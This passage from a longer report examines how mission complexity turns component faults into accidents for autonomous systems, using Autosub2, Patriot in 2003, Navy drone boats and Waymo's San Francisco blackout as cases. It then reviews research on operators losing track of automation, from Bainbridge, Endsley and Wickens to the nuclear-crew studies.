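Most pairs are harmless, but finding the harmful ones means testing them all. At one day per test, 10 pairs take two working weeks and 190 take most of a year, and testing groups of three would add to that. Scharre (2016) similarly argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a complex system has too many possible interactions, within itself and with its surroundings, for engineers to check them all during verification.

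Waymo's move onto freeways may be an example of a more complex mission creating a new hazard. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the company had to stop driving on the state's freeways in November 2026 after what the company called "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101. Roadworks are common on city streets too, but a car that meets a closed lane at freeway speed has much less time to work out where to go.

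### Conflicting goals, outside help and lost time

On the afternoon crossing, the ferry's designers can put safety above punctuality and let the boat stop whenever the situation is unclear. During the search, the swimmer may die if the boat stops, or if it hurries. Each added goal makes it harder to find a minimal risk condition that is safe for everyone.

A mission that involves other parties also depends on assumptions about them. The ferry's software may rely on the lifeboat to report its position every few seconds, on a supplier's update to leave the meaning of a command unchanged, and on an operator ashore to answer within half a minute. The ferry can pass all its own tests and still fail because one of these assumptions is false.

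Errors do damage until someone corrects them. Scharre treats the damage a failing system can do as the product of the hazard of its task and the time between the start of the failure and its correction. Suppose an operator needs three seconds to notice that a boat is off course and five to change its heading. In those eight seconds, the boat travels 16 metres at 2 metres per second, or 80 metres at 10 metres per second. Either distance may be safe in open water but too far between two fishing boats.

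### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known general theory of such accidents in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He placed systems on two scales, the first of which is how their parts interact. In linear interactions, parts affect one another in an expected order, so an operator who sees one fail can work out what comes next. When interactions are complex, a part can affect others that nobody thought were connected to it, and the operators may understand the link only afterwards.

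Perrow's second scale, coupling, measures how little slack a system has. In a loosely coupled system, people can pause, change the order of steps or find a substitute for something that has broken. In a tightly coupled one, each step quickly triggers the next, leaving little time to intervene. A post office is linear and loosely coupled, while a dam is linear and tightly coupled. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in room bookings can usually wait to be fixed. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.

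Perrow argued that in a system like the nuclear plant, small failures will sometimes combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, though they may be very rare. He also doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds parts and connections. Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons and points out that weapons of one type share their flaws, so a large number could fail at once.

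The main objection to Perrow's theory is that it is hard to test. There is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, so analysts place each system by judgement, often after it has had an accident. The claim that accidents are inevitable doesn't help to test the theory, because it is true of simple systems too. Any system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident on each mission has a 95% chance of at least one in 30,000 missions. Some researchers also point to organisations that run complex, tightly coupled operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control. No safety record could refute Perrow's defenders if they reply that those accidents haven't happened yet.

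A fair test would compare systems with equally good components and equal exposure but different complexity, and count the accidents that came from interactions. This is very difficult because accidents are rare and systems differ so much. Perrow's scales are therefore more useful for finding weak points in a design than for predicting how often it will fail. Four well-documented failures cannot settle the argument, since we know about them because something went wrong. But we can ask whether, in each case, the same fault would have done the same harm on a simpler mission.

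### Autosub under the ice

Autosub2 was a British autonomous underwater vehicle, a robot submarine with no pilot and no cable to its ship. On 22 August 2004, it was returning from a 24-hour, 144-kilometre mission under sea ice off north-east Greenland when a deep keel of ice blocked its way. Pebody (2008) reports in *Autonomous underwater vehicle collision avoidance for under-ice exploration* that the keel had drifted across the vehicle's planned route. This could happen without any component failing, because the mission lasted long enough for the surroundings to change behind the vehicle. Such a change would hardly have mattered on a short trip in open water.

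The vehicle survived that mission, and the following season its team took it to the Fimbulisen ice shelf in Antarctica. The first mission under the shelf succeeded, but during the second, on 16 February 2005, Autosub2 became trapped under 250 metres of ice, about 15 kilometres from the open sea. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, a homing beacon gave the team the vehicle's exact location, but they had no way to reach it.

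The official inquiry attributed the loss of Autosub2 to a technical failure on the vehicle, and judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely to have caused it (Strutt, 2006, *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen*). It put the probability that the underlying fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52%, in maintenance at 25%, in design at 14% and in operations at 7%. These percentages are expert judgements, because nobody could recover the vehicle to examine it.

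By that account, an ordinary component failure, perhaps in a connector or a cable, led to the loss of the vehicle because of the mission it was on. In open water, a vehicle that aborts its mission can rise to the surface and transmit its position, which usually saves it. Under an ice shelf, the same abort leaves it pressed against the ice, unable to surface.

Griffiths and Trembanis (2007), in *Eliciting Expert Judgement for the Probability of AUV Loss in Contrasting Operational Environments*, built this distinction into their use of fault logs. They condensed reports of trials and science missions into a list of every fault and incident that the successor vehicle, Autosub3, had had so far. For each entry they asked experts how likely that fault was to lead to loss in open water, near a coast, under sea ice and under shelf ice. The chance of losing the vehicle to a given fault is then

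P(loss) = P(fault) × P(loss if the fault occurs in that environment).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a power fault occurs on 2% of missions and leads to loss 5% of the time in open water and 90% of the time under shelf ice. The risk of loss is then 0.1% per mission in open water and 1.8% under the shelf, or 18 times as high. Better assembly could halve both risks, but the ratio would stay the same.

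Vehicle losses depend on more than the environment. Griffiths and Trembanis report that eight of the first ten Seagliders, another kind of underwater vehicle, were lost in waters ranging from open sea to areas with sea ice, compared with two of the next twelve. The later ones may have spent less time at sea, but early design faults could also account for much of the difference. Hydroid had made about 150 vehicles and apparently lost none, although some worked under sea ice. Ice shelves are more difficult to work under because they have no gaps through which a vehicle could surface, and vehicles still disappear there. The Maritime Executive's *University of Gothenburg AUV Goes Missing Under Antarctic Ice Shelf* (2024) reported the loss of Ran, one of the few vehicles able to work beneath the Thwaites Glacier.

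### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. The Army fielded it in the early 1980s to shoot down aircraft, but since the 1991 Gulf War has used it mostly against ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar. They had no assigned role against aircraft.

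*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a report for the Army Research Laboratory, describes two incidents in which Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In the first, the system misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. In the second, it misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, the pilot of a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one.

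Some of the causes were plain component failures. Military aircraft carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that this equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. A former head of Pentagon testing told Government Executive (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003) that tests had found communications problems in identifying friend or foe as far back as the early 1990s. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify targets, but Hawley found that the crews' training never covered this.

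The mission made these faults far more dangerous. In 30 days, the system engaged 9 enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so friendly flights outnumbered the missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The US and its allies fielded about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. An error rate of one in a million would then produce two or three mistaken engagements. The 2.5 million figure is an upper limit because no unit could see the whole sky, but it shows how a rare error can become likely when there are so many chances for it to occur.

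The two shootings amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but they were 2 of only 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%. A crew that trusted the system because it almost always identified aircraft correctly could still be badly wrong to trust its prompts to fire.

The mission's goals also conflicted. Crews have little time to respond to a ballistic missile, so Patriot ran largely automatically and the Army trained operators to trust its software. The task force thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor fit for airspace with many friendly aircraft. Patriot batteries had weak links to other air-defence systems, and in some cases even to their own battalion headquarters, so crews could not easily check what they saw against information from other units.

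The accidents depended on both the faults and the mission. The classification errors would have killed nobody if no friendly aircraft had been nearby, and the crowded sky would have been much less dangerous if the identification equipment had been reliable. Assigning a percentage of the blame to either would be misleading, especially as the task force often had too little data to establish the exact causes. The interceptor missiles themselves worked well, with eight certain successes and one probable success against the nine enemy missiles, by the task force's count.

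### Drone boats in US Navy tests

In July 2025, the US Navy was testing autonomous boats from two rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, off the coast of California when one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, the other company's boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Jeans, who reported the collision for Reuters that August, also described an accident a few weeks earlier, in which a BlackSea vessel under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Its captain was thrown into the water, but rescuers pulled him out and he declined medical attention.

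A boat that stalls on an empty test range drifts until somebody restarts it. Here, the stall led to a collision because a second boat was moving fast through the same water and did not avoid the first. The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat hitting a wave just before the collision, then apparently continuing on its course. The video does not show whether its sensors missed the stalled boat or its software detected the boat and failed to respond. Either failure in the second boat had no consequences until the test put two boats together.

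The towing accident is a simpler example of tight coupling. An unwanted burst of thrust makes a free boat speed up, and in open water an operator may have time to cut the engine. If the boat is towing another vessel with a person aboard, the same burst immediately pulls on that vessel.

Jeans's source, who had direct knowledge of the matter, blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. If that is right, much of the problem lay in combining different suppliers' products, which could each pass their own tests and still fail together. However, this explanation comes from one unnamed person, and the Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied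 some of the control software, but the pause does not establish that this software was at fault. L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

The Navy wants boats like these to move in swarms. Two boats make one pair that can collide, and 20 make 190.

### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer.

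Waymo (2026) described the sequence in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Its cars met the first dark traffic signals around noon and had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm the company began to call some cars back because its own facilities had also lost power. By 5 pm, requests for confirmation were far above usual and answers were coming late. Some cars waited at intersections, which added to the congestion. At 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

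A sudden rise in requests for help can leave most of a fleet waiting. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 remote workers support 800 cars and take half a minute to answer each question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If each car normally asks one question every two hours, about 7 arrive per minute and the cars hardly wait. Now suppose a blackout brings each car to a doubtful intersection after every five minutes of driving. The fleet would at first produce 160 questions a minute, and the queue would grow until most of the cars were waiting. At 40 answers a minute, each car gets one answer every 20 minutes. It spends 5 of those minutes driving, half a minute being helped and 14.5 minutes waiting, so about 580 cars are waiting at any moment.

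The real queue was less severe. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes when they could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Traffic caused some of the stops, and not all of them happened at dark signals. The transport authority SFCTA and the broadcaster KQED both reported about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

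Few cars failed to recover, but the delays were still harmful. SFCTA reports that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) adds that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's emergency-services hotline. Waymo argued in its filing that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules. That is hard to accept given the 40-minute ambulance delay, even if much of the city was gridlocked anyway.

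Very little of this was caused by component failure in the cars. They were designed to be cautious, and the component that broke belonged to the power company. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It says the confirmation requests dated from the company's early deployment and that Waymo was now adapting them to its current scale. It is sensible for one car to ask for help and wait, but hundreds doing so at once can block the roads. Stanford CIS noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another, so remote workers might have to free them in a particular order.

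In this episode, stopping itself caused the harm, because a car waiting in an intersection is an obstacle. This also limits Scharre's argument that a machine that stops for human approval has a natural fail-safe. The argument is reasonable for a weapon, which harms nobody on its own side while it waits.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to tell its cars that a whole region has lost power, so that they need less confirmation. These changes deal with dark traffic signals, but not with everything that can affect a fleet at once. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, July 2026) describes Waymo cars that idled in holiday gridlock until their batteries ran out, then blocked traffic for hours. An earthquake could damage roads, signals and communications together. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts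 over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), Koopman said that after the blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake.

### Can autonomy make a mission simpler?

Autonomy can remove complexity as well as add it. A submarine without a crew needs no air supply, food, escape equipment or plan to rescue people. Its software does not get tired at the end of a 24-hour mission. When Autosub2 was trapped, a vehicle and its data were lost, but a crewed submarine trapped in the same place would have been a disaster. Jeans reports only one person in the water after the Navy's two accidents, the captain of a crewed support boat.

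Removing the crew also removes the people who can repair faults. Suppose a crewed mission has 20 phases, each with a 1% chance of a fault that would end the mission, and the crew can fix half of these faults. The mission then succeeds 0.995²⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. If an uncrewed version needs only 15 phases but nobody can fix faults, it succeeds 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 86% of the time. It would match the crewed mission's success rate only if it were cut to 10 phases. An operator might still prefer the uncrewed version because its failures put no crew in danger.

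The objection is strongest when the job stays the same. A ferry that runs the same short crossing in the same weather, with fewer tasks for people to forget, may have a simpler mission than before. But organisations often use autonomy to attempt jobs they would not give to a crew, such as a day-long survey under drifting ice, or to run many more vehicles with fewer people. Longer missions, more traffic and greater dependence on a few remote workers can then add back the complexity that removing life support took away. A fair comparison has to include these changes and the work that moves from the vehicle to the shore or the control room.

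## Why do people lose track of what an automated system is doing?

The out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform a task worse when they take it over from automation, has several causes. A person can be affected by one without the others. On the ferry's daily crossing, the skipper may have to take over.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, though she took some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the expected one.

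Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with the tasks they did not know how to automate. These are often the hardest tasks, because it is much easier to write a rule for a routine situation than for one nobody foresaw.

When a person has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. Taking over then requires more skill than normal operation, but the person has had less practice because the automation does the routine work through which operators used to learn. Bainbridge expected this to get worse, because the first people to supervise an automated plant could draw on their experience of running it by hand, which their successors would lack.

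More reliable automation gives operators even less practice at taking over. In an invented example, if the ferry's software needs a takeover once every 200 hours and the skipper works 1,600 hours a year, she takes over eight times a year. If engineers make the software 20 times as reliable, she takes over once every two and a half years. The faults she meets may also be stranger, because the engineers will have fixed the common ones first. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

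A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can't verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. For example, a skipper can see that the planned track passes clear of a moored boat, but she can't tell whether the software has compared all 36 candidate headings correctly.

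Bainbridge's argument is weaker for systems that can shut themselves down safely, and she recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap. Her argument is strongest for an aircraft in flight, because somebody has to keep it stable while working out what is wrong.

### Five ways of falling out of the loop

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens. Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source of information effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The skipper would therefore be below her best for most of a two-hour watch in empty water. A busy harbour would probably hold her attention for longer. Plant managers traditionally tried to keep operators attentive by making them log readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what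 they are. Alarms work better, though someone then has to notice when an alarm has failed.

Even rested, alert operators can trust automation too much. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) calls this complacency and associates it with highly reliable automation, in which operators easily develop great confidence. Operators then detect failures late because they expect none.

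However, it can be reasonable to look away from reliable software. If a check takes five seconds and the software is wrong once in 10,000 checks, the skipper spends nearly 14 hours checking for every error she finds. That is probably worthwhile on a ferry full of passengers, but on a survey boat in open water she might do more good by looking at something else. An investigator who calls her complacent therefore needs a standard for how often she should have checked, and that standard should not depend on whether an accident followed.

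A third cause is the shift from active to passive processing. Even a skipper who watches closely and doesn't overtrust the software may understand the situation less well than if she were steering. To choose a course herself, she has to compare the alternatives and think about where each boat will be in a minute, but she can approve the software's course without doing either. A related finding in psychology, the generation effect, is that people remember things better when they have produced them than when they have only read them.

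Bainbridge observed that an operator who is running a plant remembers the results of earlier predictions and decisions. This knowledge is more useful than raw readings but takes time to build up, and a passive observer lacks it. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

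Automation can also weaken the feedback a person gets. Suppose one of the ferry's thrusters gradually loses power and the software compensates by running the other one harder. The boat stays on its track, so the skipper notices nothing until the good thruster reaches its limit and she has to take over a boat that is already swinging. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, and concluded that automatic systems should fail obviously. Kaber and Endsley cite a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine without the pilot's knowledge. Poor feedback would mislead even an attentive and sceptical person, so a late response is not always a lapse of attention.

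Finally, operators lose skills they do not use. According to studies that Bainbridge cites, an experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner, and may be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from their own clumsy correction. Even an operator who knows what is happening may be unable to control it, so lost skill can cause a bad takeover without any loss of situation awareness.

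### Does better automation make takeovers worse?

Mica Endsley, whose three-level account of situation awareness is the standard one, describes an "automation conundrum" in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017). Endsley argues that as designers make a system more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed.

This does not mean that more reliable automation causes more accidents. If the automation fails at rate f and people fail to recover from a share q of those failures, then

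accident rate = f × q.

Suppose the automation fails on one trip in 1,000 and people fail to recover in 20% of those cases, causing 200 accidents per million trips. If engineers make the automation ten times as reliable but the share of failed takeovers triples to 60%, accidents fall to 60 per million trips (100 failures × 0.6). In this example, making the automation more than five times as reliable would reduce accidents even if every takeover failed.

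A smaller gain in reliability could increase accidents. If the automation became only twice as reliable and the share of failed takeovers rose to 50%, there would be 500 × 0.5 = 250 accidents per million trips.

The conundrum matters most to an engineer who counts the person as an independent backup. After the tenfold improvement, she might still assume that 20% of takeovers fail and predict 20 accidents per million trips, when the true number is 60. Her estimate is too low because the more reliable automation has made the person a less reliable backup. Someone who multiplies the failure rates of two sensors that share a software bug makes the same mistake.

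### Experiments on navigation and moving targets

In an experiment published in 1995, Endsley and a colleague automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision. They compared different levels of operator control, then made the expert system fail so that participants had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much control people kept had a major effect on how much awareness they lost, and the results favoured intermediate levels of automation. The researchers thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lost awareness.

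These results fit the passive-processing explanation well, but they do not prove that low awareness caused the slow decisions. Automation could have lowered awareness and slowed decisions separately. For instance, people who had not been making decisions might have needed a moment to get back into the habit.

Kaber and Endsley then studied intermediate levels of automation in more detail. They divided control into four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels, from manual control to full automation, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both. This scale is separate from the four-level marine one.

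Thirty university students played a computer game in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved towards the centre of a display at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate them all, so they had to decide which mattered most.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times at random intervals, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked what was on the display, what it meant and what would happen next. This method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Because the questions come before anyone knows how the trial will end, a bad outcome cannot influence the score. The table shows the results for four of the ten levels.

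| Level | Who does the work | While the automation worked | After it failed | Understanding of the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person does everything | Most boxes missed | No automation to lose | Lower |
| 2. Action support | Person plans; computer helps to carry out the plan | Among the most boxes dealt with | Better recovery | Lower |
| 3. Batch processing | Person plans and queues boxes; computer carries out the plan | Among the most boxes dealt with | Worse recovery | Lower |
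| 8. Automated decision making | Both propose plans; computer chooses one and carries it out | Among the fewest boxes missed | Worse recovery | Higher |

Students recovered best when they had taken part in carrying out the plan. At automation levels 3 and 8, they could queue boxes in advance, and Kaber and Endsley suggest that this drew their attention to future tasks and away from the current state of the game. So people can be actively engaged and still be poorly prepared to take over if they are focused on planning.

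The awareness results are harder to reconcile with the passive-processing explanation. Students understood the task better at four levels of automation, including full automation, than under manual control. At those four levels, they did not have to choose the strategy alone. Kaber and Endsley's explanation is that the lower workload gave students more time to look at the boxes. Scores on the questions about perception and projection did not differ significantly between levels.

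*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to be a later account of the same experiment, also reports lower workload and higher awareness when the computer selected the option, but only slightly better performance. Performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone. The effect of keeping a person "in the loop" therefore depends on which part of the job she keeps.

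The game was a poor test of several causes of the out-of-the-loop problem. A ten-minute trial is too short for the decline in vigilance that Bainbridge described, and nobody loses a skill in that time. Three failures in ten minutes would also discourage people from trusting the automation too much. The recovery results are therefore mainly evidence about where people direct their attention when they share work with a computer. On a ship where the automation fails once a year, declining vigilance, lost skills and excessive trust could matter far more.

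### The lumberjack effect

Christopher Wickens, an American psychologist, and his colleagues call the expected trade-off the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall. Automation that does more should improve performance while it works and lead to worse performance when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise and defend their 2014 meta-analysis, which combined 18 experiments on the question. ("DOA" means degree of automation.)

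Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers divided a task into four stages: collecting information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of the work at a given stage or covered later stages. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the researchers only ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by outcome, counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

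They then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how well two rankings agree. Every pair of conditions is concordant if the more automated one ranks higher on the outcome, and discordant if it ranks lower. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (number of pairs).

Three degrees of automation make three pairs. τ is 3/3 = 1 if performance improves at each step and −1 if it worsens at each step. If performance is better only at the highest degree and equal at the other two, two pairs are concordant and one is tied, and the usual adjustment for ties gives 2/√(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82. The table gives the averages across experiments.

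| Outcome | Number of experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit of more automation during normal operation is well supported, but the evidence that it worsens performance during failures and reduces awareness is weaker. Five of the nine experiments on failures found worse performance with more automation. Of the 11 on awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The average effect on awareness was barely significant (p just under 0.05) on a one-tailed test, which checks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.10, which most journals would not count as significant.

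These numbers don't measure the size of automation's harmful effects. If more automation makes people recover half a second slower in one experiment and a minute slower in another, both experiments get a τ of −1, provided the differences are statistically significant. Small experiments that miss a real effect count as zero. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence that a trade-off exists than of how much weight designers should give it.

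In six experiments, the more automated system chose actions while the less automated one only analysed information. Across these experiments, τ was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable once the machine chooses for them, which is plausible because choosing an action forces a person to think about the situation. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the moving-boxes game, where students understood the task better when the computer chose for them.

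### Nuclear crews who became more aware

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students doing simplified tasks, and only three experiments used experts. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the same predictions on licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different degrees of help from a computerised system. Situation awareness increased with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The study found neither an effect on how crews handled failures nor the expected drop in workload.

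The two had doubted such predictions for some time. Their 2018 presentation, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, lists control-room studies going back to 1997. In their 2020 paper, they advise designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. Their main one was that the fault in the simulator was a plant valve that failed to close, while the computerised procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails or gives bad advice. If a reliable assistant helps crews manage a plant fault, it is not surprising that more of its help does no harm.

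They also questioned the measure of awareness, for which crews reported how important various plant parameters were at the time. An operator may know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether the valve is open. SAGAT instead tests knowledge of current values. They also objected that the experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance during failures, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to detect a difference. Finally, they noted that the crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did rise with automation.

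In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection, accused their critics of misrepresenting them on one point, and kept their sceptical conclusion.

The objection about the valve is sound, so the experiment cannot rule out the lumberjack effect. But it tested a situation that is common on ships and aircraft, where a pump or an engine may fail while the automation still works. For faults of that kind, the nuclear study is more relevant than an experiment in which a student loses a decision aid. It suggests that automation can leave trained crews with more attention for the rest of the plant. Designers have to consider both equipment failures and automation failures, and the same system could plausibly help crews with equipment failures while making automation failures worse.

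The non-significant result for failures is less informative, because it could mean that there was no effect or that the study, with eight crews per condition, was too small to find one. For this reason, one later commentator recommended Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data support the absence of an effect.

### How much warning does a driver need?

Cars provide a more direct test, because a driver may have to take over within seconds and researchers can time her response. In one simulator experiment, the car issued a takeover request either five or seven seconds before it reached an obstacle. Drivers could take over in a couple of seconds in both cases, but with five seconds' warning they braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

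A fast takeover is not necessarily a good one, because drivers can put both hands on the wheel faster than they can find out what is in the next lane. Recovery can also take much longer than these warnings allow. By some estimates, drivers returning from a high level of automation need around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, 450 metres in 15 and 1.2 kilometres in 40.

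The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A driver's first touch of the wheel, first sensible manoeuvre and return to normal steering could be spread over half a minute. If a manufacturer tests only the time to first touch, a five-second warning will look generous. Engineers should look at mirror checks and the choice of manoeuvre, as well as reaction time, to judge whether drivers understand the road again.

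With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. She may get no warning before she needs to act, so it matters how well she watches. Vasta and Biondi (2025) meta-analyzed this question in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* because earlier studies disagreed. Some had found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Findings on where drivers look were also mixed, though some studies had recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road.

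Some disagreement is expected because the causes described above can have opposite effects. A driver who distrusts the car may find it tiring to supervise, while one who trusts it may relax and pick up her phone. Their average workload could be unchanged, even though neither is driving as she would by hand.

### Does "loss of situation awareness" explain anything?

Critics call situation awareness a circular concept, and hindsight can also distort judgements about it. If a ferry hits a buoy, the investigator knows that the buoy was the hazard that mattered, but the skipper may have been fully aware of a kayak on the other side, which looked like the greater danger at the time.

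The charge of circularity, that awareness is only another word for good performance, applies less to some of the evidence. In the moving-boxes game, the experimenters measured awareness by asking questions during trials without failures, and measured recovery in other trials. Students at level 8 understood the task better than most but recovered worse. Awareness and performance can therefore differ, and more awareness, at least as SAGAT measured it, does not guarantee a better takeover.

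The objection applies more strongly to the meta-analysis. Alongside direct measures of situation awareness, it counted errors that the researchers attributed to poor awareness, such as following wrong advice from the automation without noticing. Some of its evidence that automation reduces awareness therefore shows only that people using automation made certain errors. Those errors may be a good reason to worry about automation, but counting them can't show that low awareness caused them.

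Defenders of the concept can point to the nuclear study as a real test, because crews became more aware when the theory predicted the opposite. But Wickens and colleagues then rejected the study's measure of awareness. Their reasons were sensible, but the concept becomes very hard to refute if researchers question a measure only when they dislike its result. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing on a measure before the next experiment.

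An accident investigator can explain more by stating what an operator did not know, and why, than by writing that she "lost situation awareness." For example, a ferry skipper might not have known before a collision that the port thruster was weak, because the software had compensated for the fault and no display showed it. If the investigator wrote only that she lost situation awareness, the ferry company might retrain her when it should change the display.

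A remedy can worsen the problem it is meant to reduce. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, call this an irony, following Bainbridge, and apply the idea to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation. For example, if the ferry company responded to the collision by requiring the skipper to log thruster power every ten minutes, she would have one more reason to look away from the water.

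A rival view is that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and instruments. During the night search, the thermal camera may detect a warm spot, the lifeboat crew may know which area they have searched, and the skipper may know how the current runs. Nobody has or needs the whole picture, as long as each person or program gets the right information in time. On this view, the investigator of the thruster accident would ask why the software's record of the weak thruster never reached the skipper. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a similar problem, because their weak links to other units made it hard to check what they saw.

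This approach is good at finding broken connections, and it avoids blaming people for not knowing what nobody told them. But it can make a system look more aware than it is. If a fault is recorded in a log file that nobody reads, the information is in the system but doesn't make the skipper any safer. When control passes to her, she has to act on what she understands then. Researchers using this approach therefore still need to find out what each person knew, as well as where the information was.

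## What has happened on crewed platforms?

Accident investigators can sometimes use recorders, logs and interviews to work out what a crew knew and believed. They had good evidence of this kind for the cruise ship Royal Majesty, Air France flight 447 and the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui. There is much less public evidence for recent crashes of cars with driver assistance.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

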